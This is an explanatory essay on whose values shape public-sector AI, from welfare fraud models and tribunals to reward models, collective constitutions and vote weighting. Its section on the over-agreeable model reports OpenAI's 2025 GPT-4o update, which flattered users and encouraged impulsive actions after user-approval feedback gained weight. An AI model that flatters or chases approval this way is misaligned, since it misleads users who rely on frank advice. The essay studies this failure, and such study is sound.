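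The Pulitzer Center reports that Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, had hoped Smart Check would make the system more efficient and less biased. Hans de Zwart, a researcher the city had consulted, thought using it on real people had "unfixable problems". In November 2023 he recommended ending it, because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city hadn't shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. The responsible alderman stopped the project that month, since the city couldn't be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The elected city council agreed the following April.

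In its account, the city calls citizen participation "crucial" to the model's development. Participation did shape the choice of variables, but the Participation Council had advised against the whole project. It objected first to the model's design, and the team could respond by removing variables. It also questioned whether the city should do this kind of data processing at all, which no change of variables could resolve. The city mainly used the advice to learn how to improve the model, although the council didn't want it built.

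The city still had reasons to continue. Elected politicians answer to all residents, including those who pay for welfare, and the Participation Council's advice wasn't binding. The old method could be biased too, so stopping the model wouldn't necessarily have protected applicants. A pilot could also test the claim about discrimination, and the result helped to end the project. But in the 20 months between the council's advice and the alderman's decision, the city ran a trial on real applicants, which exposed them to the risk of discrimination.

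Officials can avoid some of this by deciding beforehand what they are asking. If a project will go ahead whatever people think, asking only about its design is more honest. If stopping is possible, officials can say in advance what would make them stop, and answer an objection in principle with reasons instead of a technical change. Amsterdam set and enforced a condition about discrimination but had no equivalent test for whether the use of personal data was proportionate.

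People on welfare may also care more about the system around a model than about the model. In a Dutch doctoral thesis by Kersing (2026), a benefit recipient called Ceylan describes welfare as a trap that leaves people more damaged than when they entered. She wants recipients to be able to see every file and note the municipality keeps on them. She is only one person, but a consultation about which variables to include in a fraud model would have given her little chance to raise either point.

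Amsterdam's Participation Council no longer exists. The city discontinued it as of 2024.

### Asking advisers instead of appellants

The Administrative Justice Council monitors the British system for challenging official decisions. One of its working groups studied how a 2016–2025 programme to digitise courts and tribunals had affected the people who use tribunals. The Council's *Digital Reform and the Tribunal User Experience in the Modernised Tribunal Service* (2026) draws on interviews, focus groups, written evidence and observation of hearings. The group heard from judges, tribunal staff, government departments, and the advisers and representatives who help people appeal, but it did not interview any appellants.

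It gives two reasons for consulting advisers rather than appellants. An appellant's impression of a tribunal depends heavily on whether they won, and the case may be their only one. Interviewing appellants is also a specialist task, for which the courts service has its own research teams. Advisers have seen many cases, so they can tell a recurring fault from bad luck. They can also describe a problem without worrying that doing so will affect their own benefits or right to stay in the country.

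The first reason is weaker than it looks, because researchers can look at winners and losers separately or interview people before the decision. They can also ask about events instead of impressions. For example, someone who lost can still say whether they managed to upload their medical records, and staff can check the answer against the system's logs.

Some evidence also suggests that outsiders misjudge claimants. In the experiments by Dong and colleagues, people who knew a benefit claimant were not noticeably better than other non-claimants at guessing claimants' views on AI. The experiments didn't test advisers, and an adviser who has handled hundreds of appeals knows far more than a friend or relative does. The results therefore don't prove that the working group misjudged appellants, but they are a reason to check. The group could have asked advisers to predict how their clients would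 answer ten questions, then put the questions to 50 clients.

Even the best advisers can speak only for the people they advise. The working group acknowledges that it didn't capture the experience of unrepresented appellants, or of people who used the digital system successfully without help. These omissions could bias its findings in opposite directions, because people who manage alone may find the system easier than advisers' clients do, while those who couldn't find an adviser may find it much harder. The findings also leave out people who gave up before appealing.

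This may not matter much for practical faults. The group heard about unclear messages, trouble uploading evidence, and remote hearings with technical problems or too little privacy, all of which advisers are well placed to notice. But according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *AJC publishes final report on digitisation and the user experience*, the group also encourages the careful development of AI tools to sort cases, summarise documents and transcribe. In the British tribunal experiments, far fewer people considered the process fair when AI summarised the case file. An adviser who has to read long files may welcome a summary that the client would object to, so tribunals have more reason to ask appellants themselves about AI summaries.

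### Unrepresentative volunteers

People who volunteer for a consultation tend to have more time, confidence or interest in the subject than those who don't. Careful selection reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The citizens' juries matched the population on several characteristics, yet nearly all the jurors came through a job website, and 61% were in work compared with 76% of working-age people in the UK.

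Survey results depend on who answers. In *Who Gets What, According to Whom?*, Hannan, Chen and Joseph (2021) asked 747 American online workers to choose which of two people should receive a service or lose it. The answers varied with the participants' politics and with the service, but rarely with the wording of the question. Participants favoured older people over younger ones for palliative care and did the opposite for life-saving treatment. Surveying the right people about the specific service is therefore probably more important than refining the wording of the questions.

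In the lung exercise, staff responded to doubts about the sample by saying that informed participation mattered more than having many participants. This is a fair reply if the aim is to collect reasons, but it is less convincing when an agency turns the answers into percentages, because a different mix of participants would have produced different percentages. The network did at least publish each group's results, so anyone could see where patients and staff disagreed.

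Volunteers can also know things that a representative sample would miss. Donna Appell commented on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, a later proposal to change the score, on behalf of people with Hermansky-Pudlak syndrome, a rare genetic disorder that can destroy the lungs. These patients often need platelet transfusions, which can make it harder to find a compatible donor, so a score that gives less weight to hard-to-match patients would particularly affect them. A random sample of 1,000 Americans would almost certainly include nobody with the syndrome.

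### Consultation after the decision

That proposal had already taken effect when Appell commented on it. In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees the network, reported that more organs were going to patients out of order since the new lung score began in 2023. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) describes the response, which raised the weight on efficiency from 10% to 15% and cut every other weight in proportion. The weight on urgency, for example, fell from 25% to 23.6%. Lungs would travel shorter distances and fewer hospitals would appear near the top of each list, so staff would have less reason to skip people.

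Patients have an interest in this too, because anyone staff skip loses an offer the rules entitled them to. According to OPTN (2025) minutes, an agency representative told the lung committee that skipping had affected about 90% of patients on the waiting list. But skipping had already begun to fall, and members worried about children and short patients. Twelve members recommended no change while the network monitored the trend. Nine of them chose the 15% option in case the board insisted on acting, and three abstained.

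Three days later the board approved the increase by 30 votes to 2 as an emergency action, with public comment to follow (OPTN board minutes, 2025). In February 2026 the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other patient groups wrote to ask for an explanation. The foundation's *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026) objects that the board overrode its experts and consulted patients only afterwards, and warns of more deaths on the waiting list. The simulations did show slightly more deaths under the option the board chose, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

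In the board's defence, the change expires after 12 months unless the board makes it permanent, so comments could still affect the outcome. The network is also monitoring deaths and transplants among the groups most at risk. However, the new weights didn't take effect until May 2026, more than five months after the vote. The 2021 consultation on the original score took two months, so the board had time to consult before making the change. It might then have heard sooner from people like Vikram Pattanayak, a laboratory director who said in July that he could find no modelling for patients with antibodies against most donors.

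Late consultation also makes people less likely to suggest another way to stop staff skipping patients, because after a vote they mostly argue for or against reversing it. The foundation offered a template letter that people could submit in under a minute, and several of the published comments repeat the same four objections word for word. These letters show that people cared about the decision, but they give little information about what patients would accept instead.

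### The burden of taking part

Someone who is short of breath, or has just lost their income, may not want to spend an afternoon discussing how much weight each measure should get. Asking the same few patients or claimants repeatedly is also unfair to them. These are good reasons to ask less of people and make taking part easier, for instance by using complaints and appeal records before commissioning new interviews.

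It is a weaker argument for not asking at all, because people who are asked can still decline. Paying the jurors £100 a day treated their time as work, and a benefits agency could pay claimants in the same way if it made sure the payment didn't reduce their benefits. Intermediaries can spare people some of the effort, but they are a poor substitute on questions where their interests differ from their clients'. A template letter also saves effort, but it loses most of the detail.

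### Views formed with little information

Officials sometimes doubt that the public understands a system well enough to judge it. In the lung exercise, one attendee suggested that participants who valued survival after a transplant were thinking of many years, while the score would count only one. This was useful because the committee could lengthen the measure. If it had looked only at the percentages, it might have given more weight to one-year survival, which wasn't what participants meant.

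The jury results suggest that information can greatly affect the answers people give. Before the juries began, 23 of the 36 jurors were uncomfortable with leaving more decisions entirely to automated systems as accuracy improved. After several days of evidence, 31 chose the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes and 33 chose it for matching kidneys, although it gave no explanation. The jurors were asked different questions before and after the evidence, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. But an agency that had only the first answers would probably have predicted much more resistance.

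Jurors who have spent five days with experts are no longer typical of the people they represent. Their votes are a reasonable guide to what the public might accept if it knew more, which helps an agency choose a system. But a claimant who is refused hasn't heard those experts, and may still find an unexplained decision unfair.

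## Whose values AI developers collect

By the time a public body consults anyone about an AI tool, a developer has usually trained the model behind it to give answers that other people, mostly raters and users, approved of. Their approval is another proxy for what affected publics value.

### How a model learns from people's preferences

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns a general text model into a chatbot. It first trains the model on ideal answers from humans or existing models. Then it prompts the model, rates the responses, and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The ratings combine several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users.

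People can't rate every response during training, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their judgements. Raters or users see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, and developers adjust it until the scores fit the choices people made. Under a common formula, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

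1 ÷ (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

If two summaries have equal scores, a rater has a 50% probability of preferring either one. If three-quarters of raters prefer a short summary to a long one, the short summary has to score about 1.1 points higher. Training then favours the higher score, so the model may write short summaries for everybody, including the quarter who wanted more detail.

In a government tool, the operator is the one who can give feedback. A caseworker can tell whether a summary of an asylum interview is clear and quick to read, but will notice a missing fact only by checking the transcript. The applicant would notice the omission, but never sees the summary. If 10 summaries in 100 leave out something important and caseworkers spot three of them, the other seven may well get good ratings, perhaps even better than those of complete summaries, because they are shorter. These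 ratings would affect the model only if a developer used them to train it or to choose between versions, but those are the usual reasons for collecting ratings.

### The over-agreeable model

Even when the user is also the person affected, their approval can be a poor guide. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started withdrawing it four days later.

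OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval counts for 10% of the total, the frank answer scores higher overall, 7.7 to 6.3. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. Although nobody has decided that flattery is good, the ranking flips once approval counts for more than a third of the total.

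Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process. The company released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

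OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, blames too much focus on short-term feedback. A person may enjoy hearing that a bad plan is brilliant and still not want advice from something that praises bad plans. The episode is good evidence that short-term feedback can differ from what people want, especially since the company was admitting a mistake. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in particular, because OpenAI made several changes at once. User feedback contributed to the withdrawal, but OpenAI also judged the update against its own written rules for model behaviour, which discourage flattery, so the decision doesn't purely reflect what users wanted.

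ChatGPT's users could find out that they had received bad advice, but a caseworker who likes a summary because it confirms a first impression may never learn that refusing asylum was wrong. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction, which would help ChatGPT's users but not asylum applicants, who aren't users. The Home Office's asylum tools also run on GPT-4o, but its pilots had ended before this update, and OpenAI's account concerns only ChatGPT.

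### Asking the public to write the rules

Developers have also tried asking people directly how a model should behave. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a set of written principles. In an early experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the American public to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023).

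*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes its 1,002 participants as representative of US adults in age, gender, income and geography. Participants voted on one another's statements and could add their own after casting 30 votes. After moderation, 275 statements remained.

The researchers used software to sort participants into two groups according to how they voted. They then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other, rather than by its overall support. If the groups had 800 and 200 people, a statement that 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agreed with would have 86% support overall but score only 0.48. A statement that 86% of each group agreed with would have the same overall support but score 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would have gone into the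 constitution.

This protects a minority if its members vote alike and differently from everyone else. Benefit claimants would probably have been scattered across both groups, so the method would not have treated them as a group with its own interests.

Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from the company. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, and disability was among those with the largest improvements. It did about as well as the other model on language and mathematics. Raters found the two models equally helpful but rated the company's version slightly better for harmlessness, a difference equivalent to winning about 53 of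 every 100 comparisons.

Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model follows its constitution, but their study is still unusually good evidence that public input can change a model. The participants took part as members of the public, but the researchers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it, because an earlier trial without that filter had produced poor data. Some of the people they excluded may encounter AI mainly when an official uses it on their case.

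The experiment didn't make public drafting the norm. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) credit the current document to Anthropic staff, several Claude models and many other contributors, and thank external reviewers.

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four possible replies and explained their ranking. OpenAI then had a model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave.

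People agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. If this figure counts pairs of replies, random rankings would have agreed about half the time. The model that did the ranking had already been trained on human preference data, so the agreement may partly reflect that training rather than how well the Model Spec matches people's views. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

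OpenAI adopted some of the changes that these disagreements suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company reports changes to its rules but doesn't measure how a model's behaviour changed. It also didn't ask participants whether its proposed changes matched what they had meant.

These participants came from varied backgrounds, but they had to read English and judged replies much as a user would. OpenAI acknowledges that this left out wider effects. For instance, someone ranking answers to a request for a political message might not think about the thousands of people who could receive it. OpenAI's own reviewers considered such risks. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says OpenAI is still investing in collective alignment.

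### Users, citizens and affected people in newer projects

A developer that asks only its users about AI can underestimate how much the public worries about it, even if both groups want similar government involvement. After interviewing 81,000 Claude users, Anthropic (2026) published the largest recent survey, of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, weighted to match the population. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried that it would displace jobs, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it at all. People who used AI daily both at work and at home were less worried than the general public about every harm in the survey. But 74% of them wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, close to the 71% of all Americans.

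A developer that asked only its most enthusiastic users would underestimate the public's fears but get a reasonably accurate picture of its views on regulation. Anthropic relates the results to its policy proposals but does not report changing any model.

In November 2025, 503 people from the US and India took part in a forum on AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as partners. Participants received balanced briefing materials, questioned experts and discussed the issues in small groups. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to these if the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it.

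The samples were nationally representative, so the organisers selected people as citizens rather than as users. But Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" as one of the guiding questions, which makes the answers harder to apply to public services. Requiring the user's approval protects someone whose agent is about to spend their money, but in a benefits office the user is the caseworker, so the same safeguard gives the claimant no say. Neither account reports that a company changed a product as a result.

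| Project | Participants | Sampled as | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective constitution | 1,002 US adults familiar with generative AI | Members of the public | An experimental model with less measured bias |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | A varied public, judging replies as users would | Changes to written rules |
| Anthropic's 2026 survey | 51,993 Americans | Members of the public | No change to a model |
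| Forum on AI agents | 503 people in the US and India | Citizens, asked partly about users | No change to a product |

None of these projects selected people because an AI system had affected a decision about them. That is reasonable for broad principles such as impartiality, which claimants and everyone else may want. This approach is less useful for deciding whether a summary should include the date an applicant first received a threat.

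CIP has moved from general principles towards tests. In October 2026, it reported using input from 2,200 people in the US, UK and India to build an evaluation of how models handle free expression. CIP's *Democracy and AI* says Meta and Cohere were among the organisations that used its earlier public consultations to question their assumptions and decide what to evaluate. The consultations could therefore influence models indirectly, though this account of their use comes from CIP, which ran them.

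Another idea is to have AI agents take part in discussions on people's behalf. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) reports a study of this with 746 people. Most preferred to take part themselves, but they preferred having an agent to the simplest alternative, giving their views to a single AI model. When people rated the fairness of each option, agents closed 82% of the gap between the single model and taking part themselves. For satisfaction, agents closed 68% of the gap.

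Agents might be useful where confidential files prevent open discussion, as in asylum cases. But an agent had more influence on the result when its instructions made it wordier or less cooperative. People who know how to instruct an agent could therefore gain an advantage over those who don't, as people with good lawyers do now.

### What benchmarks leave out

Developers also use benchmarks, standard sets of scored tasks for comparing systems, to decide what to improve. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, reviewed more than 1,300 papers on benchmarks for AI agents. Drawing on research in public administration, they looked for benchmarks that test a whole process instead of isolated tasks, use realistic work, cover tasks specific to the public sector, and report both cost and fairness.

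No benchmark met all these criteria. Of the papers analysed, 20.7% reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness and 77.6% reported neither, while only one reported both. Just eight of the process-based benchmarks were specific to the public sector, and they focused on judicial administration, climate finance, logistics and security, which bear little resemblance to the work of a benefits office.

Rystrøm and colleagues used an AI model to classify the papers and compared its labels with their own on a sample of 54. The human reviewers agreed with one another less about fairness than about any other criterion. However, even if the review missed two of every three papers that measured fairness, such papers would make up less than 6% of those reviewed.

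A fairness score also might not measure the right thing. The review counted any fairness measure, whether or not it suited the task. One benchmark praised in the review compares an agent's performance across 11 languages, which would be relevant to asylum work, but such a comparison might not show whether applicants think a summary kept the important parts of their account.

### What the developer of a case summariser could do

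The developer of a tool that summarises interviews could ask the people interviewed to check the summaries. Before seeing the summary, each person would list the five things they most wanted the official to know, because a fluent summary might make them forget what is missing. They would then read the summary, with an interpreter if necessary, and mark which of the five it kept, left out or got wrong.

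Applicants may worry that criticizing a summary will harm their case, and their files are confidential. A developer could instead pay people whose cases have ended, or have volunteers give interviews about other events in their lives. Some people will list missing facts that are irrelevant to the legal decision, and some may want the summary to make their case look stronger. An independent reviewer could check each complaint against the transcript and record separately whether the missing fact was legally relevant.

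The developer could also test how well caseworkers' approval predicts interviewees' approval by showing both groups the same pairs of summaries and asking which summary in each pair is better. If the groups agreed on 90% of the pairs, caseworkers' ratings might be good enough for routine use. If they agreed on only 60%, training on those ratings would often favour summaries that the interviewees thought were worse.

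Error rates need to be public and broken down by language and group, which takes more testing than an overall rate does. If a developer found serious errors in 18 of 100 summaries from rarer languages, the true rate could easily be about 7.5 percentage points higher or lower. Narrowing that margin to four points would require testing about 350 such summaries. The developer should also count invented facts separately from omissions, because a caseworker who checks the summary against the transcript will find invented facts more easily.

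Some errors will come from the interpreter or the transcript, not the summary. Affected people won't care where an error came from, but the developer can fix only its own part.

Good results in a developer's tests don't guarantee good results in a particular office, so the developer could supply tests for deployers to run on their own cases. Staff could take 50 old transcripts, add one decisive fact to each near the beginning, middle or end, and see whether the summary keeps it. If the tool kept 48 of 50 facts near the beginning but only 41 of 50 in the middle, caseworkers would know where to read most carefully. Staff could also change only the applicant's nationality and compare the summaries.

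They would need to repeat the tests whenever the underlying model changed. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in its first year. A department that can keep using a fixed version has more control over when it retests, but will probably have to upgrade eventually.

### Who should set the values

Developers can reply that they don't know every use of a general model. The same model might summarise asylum interviews, draft recipes and check computer code, and its developer can't consult everyone these uses affect. The developer also doesn't know which facts matter under a country's asylum law. On this view, public authorities should set the values, because they answer to voters and the law rather than to a company's owners.

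In Anthropic's 2026 survey, only 15% of American respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts. These results support limiting what developers decide alone, but they also show little trust in the federal government.

Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a few executives and US officials make the important decisions in private, so neither group is accountable enough. Austin is writing about national AI policy, but a similar problem arises in government offices. A department trying to reduce its backlog may be no more willing than a developer to ask applicants what they think.

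The public could have a larger role. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends considering their local government's use of AI and approved 35 recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes, as a starting point for discussion, a process in which the public helps to keep developing the constitution of a "sovereign" model, one under a country's own control. A national constitution would still be too general to settle what belongs in an asylum summary.

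The developers' reply is strongest for companies that make general models. It is weaker for the organisation that builds the summariser on top of one, which knows exactly what the tool is for and whose words it condenses. Public authorities can decide which mistakes are unacceptable, but they can't retrain a model or easily discover errors that its developer has measured and kept private. It would be sensible to divide duties according to what each organisation knows and controls.

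| Duty | Best placed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report how often the model omits or invents facts, by language | Developer of the general model | It controls training and can test on a large scale |
| Test summaries with people like those interviewed | Builder of the summariser | It knows the specific use |
| Decide which facts and errors matter most | Deployer, after asking affected people | It applies the law and answers for the decision |
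| Compare summaries with later complaints and appeals | Deployer | It holds the case records |

The last two duties depend on each other. If an appeals judge overturns a refusal because the caseworker missed a fact, only the deployer can check whether the summary left it out. The deployer would have to keep the summary to check this, and then report any omission to the builder without revealing the applicant's identity.

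## How to weight people with unequal stakes

A deployer that asks claimants, taxpayers and its own staff what they value will often get conflicting answers, and then must decide how much each answer counts. Adding up the replies is also a decision about weights, because it counts everyone equally no matter how much they have at stake.

### Four rules

The simplest rule gives every person the same weight, so officials can't tilt the result by deciding who matters most. It suits decisions that affect everyone about equally, as a general election roughly does. It works badly when many people who stand to gain a little can outvote a few who stand to lose a lot.

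In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose giving people power in proportion to their stakes. A person's stake in a decision is how much it affects how well their life goes, not just how much money they have. Feeling strongly about an issue doesn't by itself give someone a stake in it. They point out that many institutions already work this way. For example, the residents of a town decide local matters without asking the rest of the country. They also argue that equal power can be disrespectful when stakes are very unequal, because it subjects the people most affected to the will of people who are barely affected.

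A third rule gives extra weight to the worst off, since the same loss does more harm to someone who has little. The fourth gives each person rights that no total of benefits to others may override, so nobody has to estimate how large those benefits are.

Suppose a new claims system would raise two people's well-being from 64 to 81 on some scale and lower a third person's from 16 to 1. Whether to adopt it depends on which rule we use.

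| Rule | Two people who gain | One person who loses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one weight | 1 each | 1 | Adopt, 2 to 1 |
| Weight in proportion to stakes | 17 each | 15 | Adopt, 34 to 15 |
| Stakes, with priority for the worst off | 1 each | 3 | Reject, 3 to 2 |
| A right against this loss | No weight | Veto | Reject |

Each weight in the third row is the change in the square root of a person's well-being, which rises from 8 to 9 for each person who gains and falls from 4 to 1 for the person who loses. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove more generally that if weights come from a function that, like the square root, gives more importance to changes among the worst off, and everyone votes for what is better for them, the winning option has the highest total on that function. Weighting votes this way also prevents majorities from preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

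Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote is still needed when officials can estimate people's stakes, because people often know roughly how much a decision matters to someone without knowing which option that person prefers. An office can tell that a claimant who lives on a benefit has a lot at stake and still be wrong about whether the claimant would accept more errors for a quicker answer.

### A system that is 40% faster

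The conjoint experiment by Dong and colleagues, in which Americans chose between AI systems for deciding benefit claims, makes it possible to estimate how much the weights matter. In the experiment, a system that was 40% faster than officials and made 10% more false rejections had a wait of 24 working days instead of 40, and a false rejection rate of 33% instead of 30%. If those rates apply to people who are entitled to the benefit, 670 of every 1,000 would get their money 16 working days sooner, and 30 more would wrongly get nothing.

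The table shows how each change affected the probability that people would choose a system.

| Change | Claimants | Non-claimants |
|---|---|---|
| 40% faster | +0.07 | +0.16 |
| 10% more false rejections | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| Sum | −0.05 | +0.05 |

If claimants are 20% of the population, as they were in the first US study, and everyone counts equally, the total is 0.2 × (−0.05) + 0.8 × 0.05 = +0.03. The system looks acceptable even though claimants would lean against it. The total is zero when claimants hold half the total weight and turns negative when they hold more. Because there are four non-claimants for every claimant, each claimant would need more than four times the weight of a non-claimant to block the system.

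However, the choice of weights would rarely change the outcome. The experiment included 25 combinations of faster decisions and extra false rejections. By the same arithmetic, both groups would lean against 22 of them, including all those with at least 20% more false rejections. The groups would disagree about only three, each with 10% more false rejections.

| Time saved | Claimants | Non-claimants | Weight per claimant at which the total is zero |
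|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.05 | +0.01 | 0.8 |
| 40% | −0.05 | +0.05 | 4 |
| 50% | −0.01 | +0.08 | 32 |

A deployer therefore doesn't need an exact weight. For the 40% system, the deployer only needs to know whether a claimant's stake is more than four times a non-claimant's, which is much easier to judge.

This calculation assumes that the effects add up, so that a shorter wait is worth the same however many errors come with it. It also treats an effect on choices as a measure of how strongly people feel, which is doubtful because someone who would lose their home after a wrongful refusal and someone with a mild preference each make one choice. If the two estimates for claimants are independent, their sum has a margin of error of about 0.04, so −0.05 is only just distinguishable from zero. The result also does not show whether either group would prefer an official.

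### Weights based on income

The current edition of the UK government's *The Green Book* (February 2026) includes a figure for the extra weight officials can give poorer people. Departments must follow the book when they plan significant public spending. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomes the edition's stronger encouragement to use such weights where they are relevant.

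The reasoning is that an extra £1,000 is worth more to a poor household than to a rich one. A group's weight is

(national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3

A group's weight is the national median income divided by the group's income, raised to the power of 1.3. Analysts first adjust both incomes for the number of adults and children in a household. The exponent is an estimate, from international evidence, of how quickly extra money loses value as income rises. A group with half the national median income has a weight of 2^1.3, or about 2.46.

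Suppose an AI tool saves a benefits office £600,000 in staff costs but wrongly refuses £500,000 to claimants in that group. Taxpayers have the national median income, so their weight is 1.

| What the office counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public finances only | £600,000 + £500,000 | +£1.1 million |
| Everyone, without weights | £600,000 + £500,000 − £500,000 | +£600,000 |
| Everyone, with weights | £600,000 + £500,000 − (2.46 × £500,000) | About −£130,000 |

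In the first row, the wrongly refused benefits count as a saving. In the second, they cancel out, because claimants lose exactly what taxpayers gain. The refusals count as a loss only in the weighted total. Analysts who use weights must show the weighted and unweighted figures together, so a minister would see that the case for the tool depends on how much extra weight poorer people receive.

Income is an incomplete measure of what people have at stake. The weight comes from a group's median income, so it is the same for a claimant whose payment arrives a week late and one who loses their entire income. The adjustment for household size also doesn't cover the extra costs of a disability, so a disabled person can look better off than they are. Even if it made sense to apply a weight designed for money to choices in an experiment, a weight of 2.46 would not be enough to reject the 40%-faster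 system.

The formula also applies only to costs and benefits that analysts can express in money, and it is difficult to put a price on being heard or treated with respect. The Green Book prefers prices inferred from people's behaviour to prices from surveys, which it considers less reliable. That preference makes sense for parks or train journeys, where people can choose how far to travel or what to pay, but less so for benefit claimants, who rarely have a choice.

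To get round this, the guidance suggests working out how valuable the missing item would have to be to change the decision. If a tool saves £600,000 by ending conversations between officials and 20,000 claimants, it saves £30 per claimant. With a weight of 2.46, the tool is worth having only if a conversation is worth less than about £12 to the average claimant. An office that doesn't know the exact value can still consider whether £12 seems too low. The Green Book leaves the final balance to decision makers and tells them not to rely on a single ratio of benefits to costs.

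### Strict priority and fixed shares

Giving extra weight to the worst off can mean serving them first or reserving a share for them. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares these two approaches for scarce public services.

Suppose an office has 200 urgent cases and 800 others, and can offer only some claimants an appointment with an official. Under strict priority the urgent cases go first, and under fixed shares each group gets half the appointments.

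| Appointments available | Strict priority: urgent | Strict priority: others | Fixed shares: urgent | Fixed shares: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100% | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| 210 | 100% | 1.25% | 52.5% | 13.1% |

With 400 appointments, the rules give identical results. With 210, an urgent claimant is 80 times as likely as another claimant to get one under strict priority, but still only four times as likely under fixed shares. Moon and Guha prove that under strict priority this kind of relative gap can grow without limit as resources become scarcer. But with 210 appointments, fixed shares leave 95 urgent claimants without one. Strict priority may still be better if urgent claimants stand to lose much more than the others and the office can reliably tell which cases are urgent. If it can't, an urgent claimant wrongly labelled non-urgent has almost no chance of an appointment under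 strict priority.

### Letting participants set the weights

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let the people involved in a service decide how much each group should count. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose the recipient for each donation, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Sending food to a nearby recipient saves volunteers time, but many donors are in wealthier areas, where need is lower.

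The system took shape over a year:

1. The researchers used earlier interviews to choose eight factors, such as travel time, local poverty and the number of weeks since a recipient's last donation.
2. Participants repeatedly chose between two invented recipients. Software used each person's choices to build a model of how that person weighed the factors.
3. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who completed every stage, ten felt that the model built from their choices represented them better, and five preferred their own rules.
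4. Participants said how much influence each group should have, and the researchers averaged their answers.
5. For every new donation, each person's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings. A member of staff sees the top 12 and makes the final choice.

All but one of the participants in Lee and colleagues' study thought that a group's influence should depend on its role. The researchers divided each group's votes equally among its members' models.

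| Group | Share of votes | Models | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 46% | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 24% | 8 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 19% | 6 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8 |

The system combines the rankings with a Borda count. With three possible recipients, each vote gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its third. Suppose the members of each group agree with one another, and the three recipients are a nearby shelter, a pantry in a poor area, and a pantry that has waited weeks for food.

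| Group (votes) | Nearby shelter | Pantry in a poor area | Pantry that has waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff (46) | 92 | 0 | 46 |
| Recipient organisations (24) | 0 | 48 | 24 |
| Volunteers (19) | 0 | 19 | 38 |
| Donors (11) | 0 | 22 | 11 |
| Total | 92 | 89 | 119 |

The shelter has the most first-choice votes, but the pantry that has waited wins the Borda count because every group ranks it first or second. A Borda count tends to favour such compromises, which limits what even a group with 46% of the votes can impose.

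Lee and colleagues tested the system on 1,760 past donations, and it spread them more evenly than staff had. On a scale where 0 means every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 means one gets them all, the system scored 42 and staff scored 68. The median distance fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5, and more food went to poorer areas.

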